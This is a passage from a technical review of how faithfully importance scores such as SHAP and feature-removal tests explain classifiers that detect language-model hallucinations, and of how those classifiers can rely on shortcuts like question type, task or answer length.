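Users often encounter these limits when two explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such conflicts. They then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several kinds of model and measured how often the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

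Part of the disagreement was between methods that report slopes and methods that report contributions. Two slope methods agreed closely with each other, as did two contribution methods. The invented logistic regression shows the same pattern, with slopes and contributions ranking the two features in opposite orders and giving similarity opposite signs. Both sets of scores follow exactly from the formula, so their disagreement is not evidence that either is unfaithful. For the same reason, agreement between two methods that share a definition adds little evidence that they are faithful.

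With more complex models, approximation error can add to the disagreement caused by differing definitions of importance. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for a logistic regression. It was also stronger on loan data with 20 features than on criminal-justice data with 7, which they suggest may be because more features allow more possible rankings. If so, disagreement could also be strong for reliability classifiers that use dozens of features.

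Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method's assumptions determine what it measures. The impossibility paper similarly limits its theorems to particular uses, such as inferring how the output would respond to a change. For a well-defined use, it recommends evaluating the model repeatedly instead of relying on a general-purpose score. For classifiers A and B, one evaluation at a similarity of 0.6 resolves the question that the SHAP value left open. Repeated evaluation usually takes little compute with a reliability classifier, since the features are few and each evaluation takes a fraction of a second.

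The reply requires users to have a precise question in mind, and they often don't. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses showed that the practitioner either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Direct evaluation also leaves the validity problem unsolved. If someone raises the similarity to 0.6 but keeps six distinct meanings, they are evaluating the classifier on an answer that may never occur.

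## Do explanations of reliability classifiers pass these tests?

Researchers have rarely tested these explanations directly. Several have published an importance ranking alongside an experiment that removes features, but mostly to justify a design, and they often don't say whether they refitted the classifier. These results show much more about how much the features overlap than about whether the importance scores accurately describe the classifiers.

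### Removing the heads with the largest weights

The clearest case is a sparse logistic regression that van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained on attention heads. An attention head is a component of a language model that, at each step, spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens (words or word fragments). The feature for each head measures how concentrated that weight is:

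feature = log T − H,

where T is the number of tokens the head can draw on and H is the entropy of its weights. The feature is 0 if the head spreads its weight evenly and log T if it puts everything on one token. Averaging over the tokens of the answer gives one number per head, or 672 numbers for Llama-3.2-3B. An ℓ1 penalty then pushes many of the weights to zero.

Using 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, van Dijk removed the heads with the largest absolute weights, and then whole groups of layers:

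| Features removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.857 |
| Top 10 heads | 0.853 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.862 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.872 |
| Early layers | 0.849 |
| Middle layers | 0.844 |
| Late layers | 0.862 |

The paper does not state whether van Dijk refitted the classifier after each removal. Refitting seems more likely, because the paper describes the layer experiment as removing layers from the feature set, and another experiment in the same series replaces each head's average with its maximum. That replacement changes the scale of every feature, so weights fitted to the averages would have made little sense.

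If van Dijk did refit the classifier, the top 50 heads are dispensable, because the other 622 contain enough information to replace them. This fits the paper's conclusion that many correlated heads share the signal. But the original classifier may still have relied heavily on those 50 heads, so the result doesn't settle whether the weights described it accurately.

If the classifier was not refitted, the result would be stronger evidence against ranking features by weight. The original classifier would have ordered the answers just as well without its 50 largest terms, so the size of a weight would be a poor guide to what the ordering depended on. One possible reason is that the features differ in scale, as the paper does not mention standardising them. Another is overfitting, since with 672 features and about 1,600 training answers, some weights may reflect accidents of the sample. The weights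 would still describe the classifier's formula correctly.

The small rises and falls in the table probably mean little. For the same model and dataset, the AUROC is 0.835 in the main results and 0.871 in a further experiment that, like the main method, averages over the answer's tokens. That difference is more than twice the largest change in the table. A large loss would still have been visible, so we can be fairly confident that removing the top heads did no serious harm, but not that it helped.

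The layer results don't match the weights closely either. For Llama, pooled over four datasets, 54% of the heads that the penalty kept are in the middle third of the network, 31% in the last third and 15% in the first. Removing the middle layers lowered the AUROC the most, as expected from these shares. But removing the early layers also lowered it, while removing the late layers did not, even though they contain twice as many of the kept heads.

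Two controls would have made the experiment more informative. Removing 50 random heads would show how much losing any 50 heads matters, and training on the top 50 alone would show whether they are enough.

### Many heads, little to choose between them

Other work supports the idea that attention heads overlap. *HalluTracer* (2026) fitted a separate logistic regression to every head and then built detectors from one head per layer. In all nine conditions, picking that head at random gave an AUROC within 0.7 percentage points of picking the best one. Averaging the five best heads in each layer changed the result by at most 0.1 points. However, the detector averages its readings over all the layers, so a weak head in one layer has little effect, and the heads may differ more than this comparison suggests.

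A classifier can also perform well with a small set of features. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses sink scores. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from the tokens that follow it, and the classifier uses the highest few scores from each attention head. A logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty kept between 1% and 4% of the features and performed about as well as one without the penalty. On school mathematics problems, it kept 38 of 6,720 features. In *AggTruth* (2025), some detectors that used only selected heads did better than detectors that used all of them.

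These findings are compatible with van Dijk's, because when many heads are similar, a classifier needs only a few of them, and no particular set is required.

The amount of overlap varies. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) fitted a logistic regression to the ratio of attention that each head gives to different parts of the text. About 5% of the heads had much larger weights than the rest, and the same heads ranked highest across 100 random seeds. Most heads did poorly as the only feature, although on a Mistral model nearly all of them did well. Removing the top heads would presumably hurt performance more where most heads do poorly alone than on the Mistral model.

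### Seven sources of a token's probability

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report both SHAP values and the results of removing features for the same kind of classifier. They study language models that answer from retrieved passages, and count an answer as hallucinated if it contains anything inconsistent with those passages.

TPA builds its features from how a transformer, the standard type of language model, produces a token. The model keeps a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. TPA computes the probability that the vector would give to the token the model actually produced, before and after each addition, and treats the difference as that addition's contribution. Each difference is measured from the probability where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up exactly to the token's final probability.

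There are seven sources. Three are the initial embedding (the vector for the latest token before any layer has changed it), the feed-forward layers (which researchers often treat as where a model stores what it learned in training), and the final LayerNorm (which rescales the vector just before the output). The other four divide attention's contribution by where it was directed: the user's query, the retrieved passages, the earlier part of the answer, or the current token.

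The total contribution from attention is exact, but the way it is divided among heads is partly a convention. Within each layer, Lu and colleagues divide the contribution in proportion to the exponential of each head's effect on the token's score. For example, two heads with effects of +1 and −1 would get 88% and 12%. The second head's share has the same sign as the first's, even though the second head lowered the token's score.

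A high contribution from the feed-forward layers may be normal for "the" but suspicious for a name, so the method averages each of the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 features. An ensemble of five XGBoost classifiers uses these features to predict whether the answer is hallucinated. On RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 for Llama2-7B to 0.91 for Mistral-7B.

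The dominant feature in the SHAP analysis varied by language model. For the Llama2 models and Mistral-7B, it was how much the retrieved passages contributed to nouns, with low values pointing to hallucination. For Llama3-8B, it was how much the passages contributed to prepositions and similar words. The query's contribution to nouns was also among the top features for Mistral-7B.

Lu and colleagues then removed one source at a time, across all parts of speech, and measured F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed hallucinations. Removing the retrieved passages or the feed-forward layers consistently lowered F1, in one case by 3.0 points on Llama2-7B. Removing the final LayerNorm lowered it by 5.8 points on Llama3-8B. Both drops are several times larger than the variation between random seeds. In a few cases F1 rose slightly, for example when they removed the current token's contribution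 for Mistral-7B.

These removals are at best a loose check on the SHAP ranking, because SHAP rates single features and each removal takes out 18 at once. For Llama3-8B, the top SHAP feature comes from the retrieved passages, but the large loss comes from removing the LayerNorm features. Both results can hold because 18 moderately important features can together matter more than one very important one. A fairer test would add up the SHAP values within each source for every answer and compare the size of these totals with the losses. The paper also doesn't state whether the losses were measured with or without refitting, which matters here as it did for van Dijk's heads.

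Even with refitting, the losses would be hard to interpret, because the seven sources add up to the token's probability. Lu and colleagues point out that this probability is itself a useful sign of error. The classifier needs all seven sources to recover it, so some of the loss attributed to LayerNorm may come from losing the token's probability. Adding that probability as a separate feature before removing LayerNorm would distinguish the two effects.

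The evidence for splitting by part of speech is stronger. Classifiers trained on seven plain averages had F1 scores 1.8 to 4.6 points lower on RAGTruth. Because these classifiers take a different number of inputs, they must have been trained separately. The comparison therefore shows that the split adds useful information, but not which of the 126 features supply it.

### A feature that changes sign

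In the SHAP results, a high contribution from the final LayerNorm to numbers pushes the classifier towards "hallucinated" for Llama2-7B but away from it for Llama2-13B. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models may use LayerNorm differently, but this finding is not enough to support that interpretation.

Correlated features could produce the same reversal. Let L be LayerNorm's average contribution to the numbers in an answer, and R the sum of the other six. If the language model gives nearly all its numbers a probability close to 1, then R is close to 1 − L. The following three formulas for the logit of hallucination then differ only by a constant, which the classifier's intercept can absorb:

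2L, −2R and −L − 3R.

All three rank the answers identically, but a high L indicates hallucination in 2L, has no effect in −2R, and indicates a faithful answer in −L − 3R. Boosted trees are probably less prone to this than linear models, because they choose one split at a time and seldom build up large effects that cancel. It can still happen in them, and retraining each model on new samples of answers would show whether the direction of a feature's effect is stable.

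The sign reversal may also come from how missing words are treated. An answer without numbers gets a zero for all seven features that concern numbers. If LayerNorm's contribution is usually positive, a low value may therefore only mean that the answer contains no numbers. Even if LayerNorm works the same way in both models, the sign could then reverse because one model hallucinates more often in answers with numbers than in other answers, while the other does so less often.

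It is also unclear what the LayerNorm feature measures. TPA estimates token probabilities inside the network without the rescaling that the language model always applies before producing a token. LayerNorm's contribution is the difference between the last of these estimates and the probability the model actually assigns, so it depends on the length of the internal vector. That length can differ between two separately trained models for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

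A simple check would be to measure, using only answers that contain numbers, how well the LayerNorm feature alone separates hallucinated answers from the rest for each language model. If the direction still reverses between the models, the difference is in the data and not just in how the trees divided credit among features. Linking the reversal to model size would still require more than two models. The SHAP plots alone establish only that the two classifiers respond to the feature in opposite directions.

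### Does a good detector show that the chosen tokens were enough?

*LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an explanation as a component of its detector, so the detector's accuracy might seem to test the explanation. The method first trains a small neural network, the proxy classifier, to predict whether an answer is factual from the language model's internal state at the last token. It then uses DeepLIFT to find which tokens in the answer influenced that prediction.

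DeepLIFT compares the value of each unit in a network with its value on a baseline input, here a row of padding tokens, and passes the differences back from the output to the input. The contributions it assigns to the input add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the actual input and the baseline. Wang and colleagues reduce each token's contributions to a single positive number, which discards their direction, and rescale these numbers to sum to 1 over the answer. They then select tokens from the highest score down until the selected tokens account for 80% of the total. A second, separately trained detector uses the internal states of those tokens to predict whether the answer is reliable.

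The choice of tokens made a clear difference to this second detector. For Llama2-7B, the AUROCs in per cent were:

| Tokens used | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Last token only | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| Least probable tokens | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| Tokens with most bearing on the meaning | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 88.2 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients, another attribution method | 86.5 | 87.2 |

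In Wang and colleagues' comparison, all four attribution methods beat all three simpler selection rules on both datasets and for both language models. The attributions therefore seem to contain information about which features a detector should use.

That is some evidence that the chosen tokens are sufficient for predicting correctness, but the design weakens it. The full set of tokens includes every chosen token, so it can't contain less information, yet it gives a lower AUROC. The comparison must therefore partly measure how easily the second detector learns from a shorter sequence. The paper doesn't test a random selection of the same size, which would show how much of the gain comes from shortening alone, or train a detector on the discarded tokens, which would show how much information they contain.

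The selection may not be very narrow, either. If all the scores in a 50-token answer are equal, the 80% rule keeps 40 tokens. Wang and colleagues do not report the share it typically keeps. Each token's internal state also contains information from earlier tokens, mixed in by attention, so discarding a word's own state doesn't remove that word's influence from the states of later words.

LAFaCT's accuracy is an even weaker test of faithfulness, because the detector that benefits from the explanation is not the classifier that DeepLIFT explained. When Wang and colleagues swapped in proxy classifiers with different designs and accuracies, the final AUROC barely changed. That consistency is a strength in a detector, but it makes the AUROC weak evidence of how well DeepLIFT described any one proxy. Song and colleagues' coin example also shows that an explanation can score well without describing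 the model.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to mark the words that carried the main factual claim of each answer, and found that these words had higher scores. This supports the plausibility of the explanations, but a plausible explanation does not guarantee that the detector is right. In one of their failure cases, a language model calculating the cost of a lunch multiplied the wrong price by three and got $27 instead of $18. The explanation highlighted the calculation, as a reader would want, but the detector still accepted the answer as correct.

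A direct test would measure sufficiency on the proxy classifier itself. It would replace the unselected tokens with padding and compare the resulting change in the proxy's output with the change when the same number of tokens is selected at random.

### Do rankings hold from one dataset or model to the next?

The explanations of van Dijk's classifier mostly do not pass these tests. Van Dijk repeated the training with ten random seeds on each of four datasets and listed the heads that the penalty kept most often. Of the 32 heads listed for Llama, only three appear under more than one dataset. One of these three was kept in all ten runs on TruthfulQA and nine of ten on TriviaQA, but it is not listed for the other two datasets. One Mistral head appears under three datasets, and no head in any model appears under all four.

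Stability across seeds is therefore weak evidence of stability across datasets. On GSM8K, for example, all ten runs use the same 1,319 questions, so if an ℓ1 penalty keeps only one of two nearly identical features, it may well keep the same one in every run but the other one on a different dataset.

Van Dijk also found no head that the penalty chose in all three model families. This is not very surprising, because the models were trained separately and their heads have no common numbering. Head 18 in layer 13 of Llama has no special relation to head 18 in layer 13 of Mistral, so two models could work the same way without sharing head positions. Matching heads by behaviour would be more meaningful, and van Dijk suggests grouping them this way in future work. Van Dijk warns against viewing the classifier as an explanation of how models represent uncertainty, and describes it as a tool for extracting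 a signal.

Like single heads, broader groups of features can shift in importance. *CrossHallu* (2026) trained detectors on internal states, attention and token probabilities, separately and in every combination. Internal states were a strong signal within a dataset and when the subject changed. When the language changed, their advantage shrank, and attention and token probabilities helped to close the gap.

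*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Two of its eighteen signals, one of them the entropy of attention, account for over 88% of a random forest's importance in all seven language models tested. But the paper's formula for the number of features suggests that these two signals have a separate value for every head. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, they would then fill 2,048 of 2,131 columns, or 96%. Dividing importance evenly among the columns, regardless of their usefulness, would favour these signals just as consistently.

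### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare SHAP, split gain and permutation importance on one reliability classifier, or to plant an effect of known size in one. Binkowski and colleagues come closest. They remark that SHAP spread importance over more features than the weights of their sparse logistic regression did, but that the top features largely overlapped.

This can't be a straightforward comparison of two methods on one classifier. Interventional SHAP gives zero to any feature with a weight of zero, so on the sparse classifier it could not have spread importance across more features than the weights do. Either Binkowski and colleagues applied SHAP to a classifier with more non-zero weights, or they used a conditional version. If it was a different classifier, the overlap suggests that the top of the ranking stays similar when the penalty changes. The two methods'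 results had little scope to differ, because a logistic regression's interventional SHAP values on the logit scale are simple multiples of its weights.

The results of removing features sometimes agree with a ranking. In *AURORA* (2026), removing the feature that performed best alone, a measure of skewness, also reduced accuracy on familiar data the most, from 98.1% to 96.6%. But that ranking comes from training on each feature separately, so the agreement doesn't test rankings based on SHAP or weights. In *BEACON*, the effects of removal are too small to test a ranking. The full classifier's AUROC varied from 0.794 to 0.825 over five random seeds, a wider range than the largest loss from removing features.

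Two studies from other fields make a more direct comparison. One of them, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), concerns the detection of attacks on networked devices. The feature Number ranked high on XGBoost's built-in importance measure, but retraining without it on the same 5 million observations changed F1 by less than 0.00003. The paper concludes that high built-in importance does not make a feature indispensable.

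*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) compares the effect of removing features with their SHAP rankings. It tests twelve kinds of classifier that predict whether a fragment of a tumour protein will provoke an immune response, and repeats the whole cross-validation for each set of features. Average balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.719 with every feature and 0.714 without the gene name. It fell to 0.629 when the patient's HLA type, an inherited immune marker, was also removed, and was 0.686 with HLA type alone. The paper concludes that HLA type matters and that the gene name is dispensable, although SHAP ranked the gene name highly.

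The word "contrary" is fair if readers take the SHAP ranking as a list of the features a new classifier would need. But the study refitted its classifiers, so the result doesn't show that the ranking was wrong about the original ones, which may have relied heavily on the gene name.

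## Does the classifier rely on evidence about the answer or on shortcuts?

Suppose a reliability classifier is trained on a dataset where half the questions are yes/no and half are open-ended. The language model got 80% of the yes/no questions right and 20% of the open-ended ones. The classifier's only feature is question type, and it outputs 0.8 for yes/no questions and 0.2 for open-ended ones. These probabilities match the data exactly, and the classifier's AUROC is 0.8. For a yes/no question, question type has a SHAP value of +0.3 relative to the average output of 0.5, which faithfully describes the computation. But if the language model answers the same question "yes" once and "no" another time, the classifier gives both answers 0.8, even though one of them must be wrong.

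Question type is a shortcut here because it correlates with correctness in the dataset but isn't evidence about the particular answer. Removal tests can't expose this problem, because neutralising the feature changes the output by exactly the predicted amount and the explanation passes. A reader can still wrongly conclude that something about the answer caused the high score.

### How well does length alone detect errors?

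Length is a property of the answer itself and is easy to measure. *The Illusion of Progress* tested it on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages, and NQ-Open, a set of Google searches. The prompt asked for brief answers, with or without five worked examples, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors when longer answers are treated as more likely to be wrong, averaged over the three datasets.

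| Language model and prompt | ROUGE labels | Labels from the judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 |

With ROUGE labels and no examples, length looks like an excellent detector for Mistral. The judge's labels remove about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The reason is the bias towards short answers that Santilli and colleagues found in ROUGE. If the reference answer has g words and the answer contains all of them among its n words, in the same order, the score is

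2g / (n + g).

Suppose a question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words, so its ROUGE score is 2/13, or 0.15, which is below the usual threshold of 0.3. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words counts as wrong. On NQ-Open without examples, 7.8% of Mistral's answers passed the ROUGE threshold and the judge accepted 39.0%, so at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted must have failed on ROUGE. A faithful explanation of a classifier trained on such labels would show a strong penalty for length.

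Some of the length effect remains with the judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to further ones. Refusals may also contribute, because the study counts them as errors and a refusal is usually a whole sentence, while a correct answer may be one word. With five examples, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions. But refusals can't explain all of the effect, because length still had an AUROC of 0.729 for Mistral on TriviaQA in the same setting, where it refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

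Length is also less reliable than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. With examples and the judge's labels, length did about as well for Mistral as Eigenscore (0.694), which measures how much the internal states vary between repeated answers, but worse than semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, it did much worse than both semantic entropy (0.773) and perplexity (0.784). A related measure, the variation in length across ten repeated answers, reached 0.751 for Llama but only 0.610 for Mistral, where it fell close to chance (0.530) without examples.

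### What does the question give away?

A classifier can predict errors without any information about the answer if some questions are more likely than others to get a "correct" label. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such shortcuts, including the question's type and subject. On the Mintaka dataset, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes/no questions right and 40% of those with numerical answers. On ParaRel, a collection of factual questions in 31 domains, the model's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many domains.

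Flawed questions are a more troubling source of shortcuts. ParaRel lists "physics" as the only correct answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a classifier can raise its AUROC by learning where the marking is bad and predicting failure for any question about someone's field.

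Seo and colleagues estimate the combined effect of such cues with a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). A separate, very small model (22.7 million parameters) converts each question into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses only those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. Because none of the classifier's input comes from Llama, its AUROC measures how well correctness can be predicted from the question alone. The AUROC was 0.826 on ParaRel and between 0.66 and 0.71 on the five other datasets.

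They then compare this with a classifier that reads Llama's own hidden state just before it answers. The hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes both the question and whatever the model has retrieved about it. On ParaRel the difference was

0.888 − 0.826 = 0.062.

Seo and colleagues attribute this remainder to Llama's awareness of its own knowledge. The calculation assumes that the small model captures the same facts about the question as Llama does, and that what the small model knows doesn't help predict what Llama knows. It also assumes that the effects of the two kinds of information add together.

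The last assumption probably understates the model's own contribution. The paper calls AQE Shapley-based, but AQE uses only one order, in which the question comes first and gets credit for everything the two sources share. Seo and colleagues regard Llama's confidence in the first word of its answer as mostly free of question-side information, and that confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.710 on ParaRel. If confidence stands in for the model's side, that side contributes 0.210 above guessing when it comes first and 0.062 when it comes last, for an average of 0.136. With that average, the question's share of the total advantage over guessing falls from 84% to 65%, which is still the larger share.

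Seo and colleagues' experiments with altered datasets don't depend on this accounting. When they trained the classifiers on some ParaRel domains and tested them on others, the AUROC of the question-only classifier fell from 0.826 to 0.576 and that of the hidden-state classifier fell from 0.888 to 0.703. A single confidence score did better in the new domains, reaching 0.731, slightly more than its 0.692 in the original domains. They computed it by telling Llama to answer in one word and averaging the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token. Without the one-word instruction, the score's AUROC fell from 0.710 to 0.595, so simple features can also do worse in new domains.

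### Recognising the task instead of the error

A classifier can use the type of task as a shortcut, just as it can use the type of question. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, the collection of labelled answers that Lu and colleagues used for TPA. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising.

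Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that calls every data-to-text answer hallucinated and every other answer sound. Its AUROC was 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares how much a model draws on the supplied passage with how much it draws on stored knowledge, scored 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another. Within single tasks, the first version did much worse:

| Answers tested | AUROC of ReDeEP |
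|---|---|
| All three tasks together | 0.732 |
| Question answering | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 0.577 |
| Data-to-text | 0.395 |

On data-to-text answers it ranked errors worse than chance. The pooled figure can still be high because error rates differ between tasks, so recognising the task separates many of the answers. Telling easy datasets from hard ones may have helped the classifier in *BEACON* in a similar way. The features in TPA could also help identify the task, since structured data probably leads to a different mix of nouns and numbers from ordinary prose.

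These detectors find some signal beyond the task shortcut. A logistic regression on Llama's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.795 on the pooled data and between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task. That signal did not carry over to other data. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the overall AUROCs ranged from 0.485 to 0.552. Even within RAGTruth, the logistic regression scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on a task it had not been trained on.

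Failure on new data is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the comparison with the simple rule, because a classifier may have learned a real sign of error that takes a different form in another dataset. ReDeEP's performance also depends on which dataset was used to tune its settings. For Llama-3-8B on the Dolly dataset, its AUROC was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

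### When is difficulty legitimate evidence?

Using these shortcuts is arguably legitimate when the goal is a forecast, because hard questions produce more wrong answers and ignoring that would make the forecast worse. Mbacke and colleagues use such information on purpose, and 44 of their 48 features describe the language model's record on similar questions. In the invented example, if an organisation accepted only yes/no answers and sent the rest to a human checker, 80% of the answers it accepted would be correct, compared with 50% if it accepted everything.

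This objection holds as long as the labels are right and the success rates stay the same. The labels are wrong in Bernoulli's field, where the supposed difficulty comes only from how the answers were marked. Success rates can change whenever the questions do. If new yes/no questions are harder and the language model gets only 55% of them right, the classifier will still give them a score of 0.8.

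A change in the mixture of questions can instead lower the classifier's AUROC without harming its calibration. If every new question is a yes/no question and the model still gets 80% right, the classifier gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5, but its probabilities remain perfectly calibrated. SQuAD consists entirely of question answering, so a detector that had learned only to recognize the task would have an AUROC of about 0.5 there for this reason alone. Dubanowska and colleagues' results show that the detectors no longer ranked answers usefully. Finding out whether their probabilities were also wrong would take a separate test of calibration.

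Difficulty is also too coarse for some decisions. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln. A classifier that relies on the subject would reject the model's correct answers about Lincoln. Difficulty also can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. It would be accurate and useful to explain a score based on difficulty as "questions like this are usually answered correctly", but wrong to explain it as "this answer looks reliable", even though both explanations could accompany the same score and SHAP value.

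### When the language model takes the shortcut

Features that describe the answer can also mislead if the language model relies on a loose association. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, give an example from SimpleQA. When asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020, the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery" instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured the association between two terms by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. For "computer scientist", the value was 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

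To test whether this pattern is general, they asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models SimpleQA questions, ten times each. They sorted the questions into five groups by how strongly each question was associated with the model's most common answer. Stated confidence and agreement between the ten answers both rose with association. These averages seem to include correct answers, so some of the rise may be justified. More worryingly, on the two smaller models, every detector they tried, including perplexity and classifiers trained on internal states, got worse as association increased. In the group with the strongest association, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

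Wang and colleagues also created the association deliberately, by training small language models on profiles of invented people whose surnames determined an attribute, such as birthplace, with probability ρ. When ρ was 0, some detectors could tell questions about people in the training data from questions about people the model had never seen. By ρ = 0.9, most of them failed. Wang and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. In some regions of the data, one of the two labels, +1 or −1, has probability 0.99, and elsewhere both are equally likely. The best prediction in the predictable regions has a size of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that certain regression models approach this value there even for cases they have never seen, so a fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 can't flag those cases.

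The experiment and the theorem both count an answer about an unseen case as a hallucination, even if it is correct. In the theorem's predictable regions, a guess about a new case would be right 99% of the time, so a forecast of correctness should be confident. The SimpleQA results are more relevant to reliability classifiers because SimpleQA's labels separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a classifier gives the answer about Adve a high score because ten repeated answers agree. The explanation "agreement, +0.2" is faithful, and agreement is evidence about the answer rather than the type of question. The explanation still misleads, because agreement is weaker evidence when a strong association would make the model give the same answer every time. A developer could add a measure of association as a feature, which might let a tree-based classifier learn when to discount agreement.

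### Which shortcuts can an importance score reveal?

An importance score can reveal a shortcut when the shortcut has its own named feature. For example, the detector in *HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) splits a vision-language model's description of an image into small pieces, such as an object or an object with its colour, and predicts whether each piece is true of the image. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the most important feature was the piece's position in the description, with a score of 0.2142, followed by the number of pieces in the description, at 0.0309. The paper does not name the method behind these scores.

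Nath and colleagues infer that hallucinations tend to appear at particular positions. A model may indeed describe the obvious objects first and then start inventing others. But the labels could also produce the same ranking, because the procedure marks an object as hallucinated if the reference annotations don't contain it. A real but minor object mentioned near the end of a description would be marked as hallucinated if the annotations left it out.

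The design of the features may also make the detector rely more on position. The formulas for many other features, including perplexity and repetition, average over all the generated text. If the detector uses them that way, each has the same value for every piece of a description, and position is one of the few features that can separate a true piece from a false one beside it. Retraining the detector without position would show how much of the reported AUROC of 0.917 depends on it. For comparison, an earlier version of the method that didn't use position scored 0.658 on the same images.

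*PHRBENCH* (2026) is a less obvious case, with a target narrower than correctness. Each prompt contains a planted false statement, and a response succeeds only if it explicitly corrects the statement and then answers the question correctly. Boosted trees predicted success with an AUROC of 0.847, using only 24 features of the prompt. The length of the whole prompt accounted for 20.7% of the total SHAP importance. The next two features named were whether the false statement broke a rule of the subject (7.4%) and how localised the error was (7.2%).

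A longer prompt could make the false statement harder or easier to notice. But the questions come from eight existing benchmarks in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, whose prompts probably differ in length, so length may partly indicate which benchmark a question came from. Measuring the importance of length within each benchmark would help separate these two explanations. *PHRBENCH* also reports that SHAP found only weak interactions between features, and concludes that the features capture largely complementary information. Weak interactions don't support this conclusion, because a model that adds up the effects of two identical features has no interaction between them.

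In both cases the ranking gave good reason to suspect a shortcut, but only because position or length was one of the features. Without such a feature, the shortcut shows up as the importance of a correlated feature. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a correlation of 0.894 between Eigenscore and answer length for Mistral, so length accounts for about 80% of Eigenscore's variance. A classifier with Eigenscore but no length feature could penalise long answers while its explanation showed only variation in the internal states. Adding length as a feature wouldn't necessarily expose this, because the classifier could keep most of the weight on Eigenscore and make length look unimportant.

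Shortcuts are even harder to spot when the classifier uses hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell from Llama-2-7B's activations whether a prompt belonged to the data-to-text task, and it achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. A detector that uses those activations can therefore rely on the task even if the task is not one of its input features. SHAP would divide the credit among thousands of numbered activations, and a reader could not recognise any of them as "this prompt contains structured data".

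Even though the activations contain information about the task, a given detector may not use it. One way to check is to compare the detector's scores on correct answers across tasks. If correct data-to-text answers score much lower than correct summaries, the detector is responding to the task or to something correlated with it. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend another check, which is to compare every detector with a simple rule based on known features of the dataset. Neither check needs an importance score, but both require someone to think of the shortcut first. AQE avoids this requirement for cues in the question because the small model can pick up patterns that nobody has named, although it doesn't identify them.

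## Does an important feature show why the language model was right or wrong?

An important feature usually doesn't show why the language model was right or wrong, because it can be evidence of an error without having helped cause it. For example, one of the model's internal activations might rise whenever a question names an obscure person. The model often gets these questions wrong because it has little information about obscure people, so a reliability classifier that uses the activation predicts the errors well. The activation may contribute to the errors, for instance by making the model more likely to guess. Or it may only indicate that the name is rare, in which case the errors would happen without it.

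Removal tests on the classifier can't distinguish these cases, because they change the classifier's input after the language model has finished its answer. An experimenter has to change the activation while the language model is generating its answer, or change the text it is continuing, and see whether the answer changes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) says that earlier detectors that read internal states establish that errors leave detectable traces but do not address causality.

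### Detecting errors without correcting them

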